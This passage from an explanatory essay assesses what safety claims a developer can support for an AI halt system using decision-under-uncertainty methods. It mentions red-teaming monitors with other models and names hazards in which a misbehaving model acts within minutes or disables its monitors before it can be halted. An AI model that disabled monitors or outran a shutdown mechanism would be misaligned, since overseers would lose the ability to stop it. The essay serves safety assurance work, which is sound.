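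The developer is justified in saying "for any reason", which covers unlisted hazards, because the claim rests on how the halt system works and a reviewer can examine each of its conditions. Staff can run a drill without warning, count the running copies and use other models to attack the monitors. Info-gap analysis provides the 56-minute figure, which shows how far off the 12-minute estimate can be without breaking the limit. RDM could identify the combinations of slow detection and slow decisions that would break it.

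The frameworks cannot support this broader wording:

> The halt system keeps our models acceptably safe against all hazards, including those nobody has identified, because it performed well across thousands of possible futures.

Good performance in the futures analysts specified is little evidence about hazards that act differently. The wording also omits the conditions under which the system works. Adding more futures would not fix it, because "acceptably safe" depends on how often a hazard will break those conditions, for example by acting in five minutes or by disabling the monitors first. RDM and info-gap theory are designed to work without that frequency, so neither can provide it.

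Under the narrower claim, a decision-maker has more to consider. Barrett and colleagues propose that the person who approves a deployment should state what they do not understand and whether it matters. For the halt system, that statement would have to include how quickly an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour could do serious harm.
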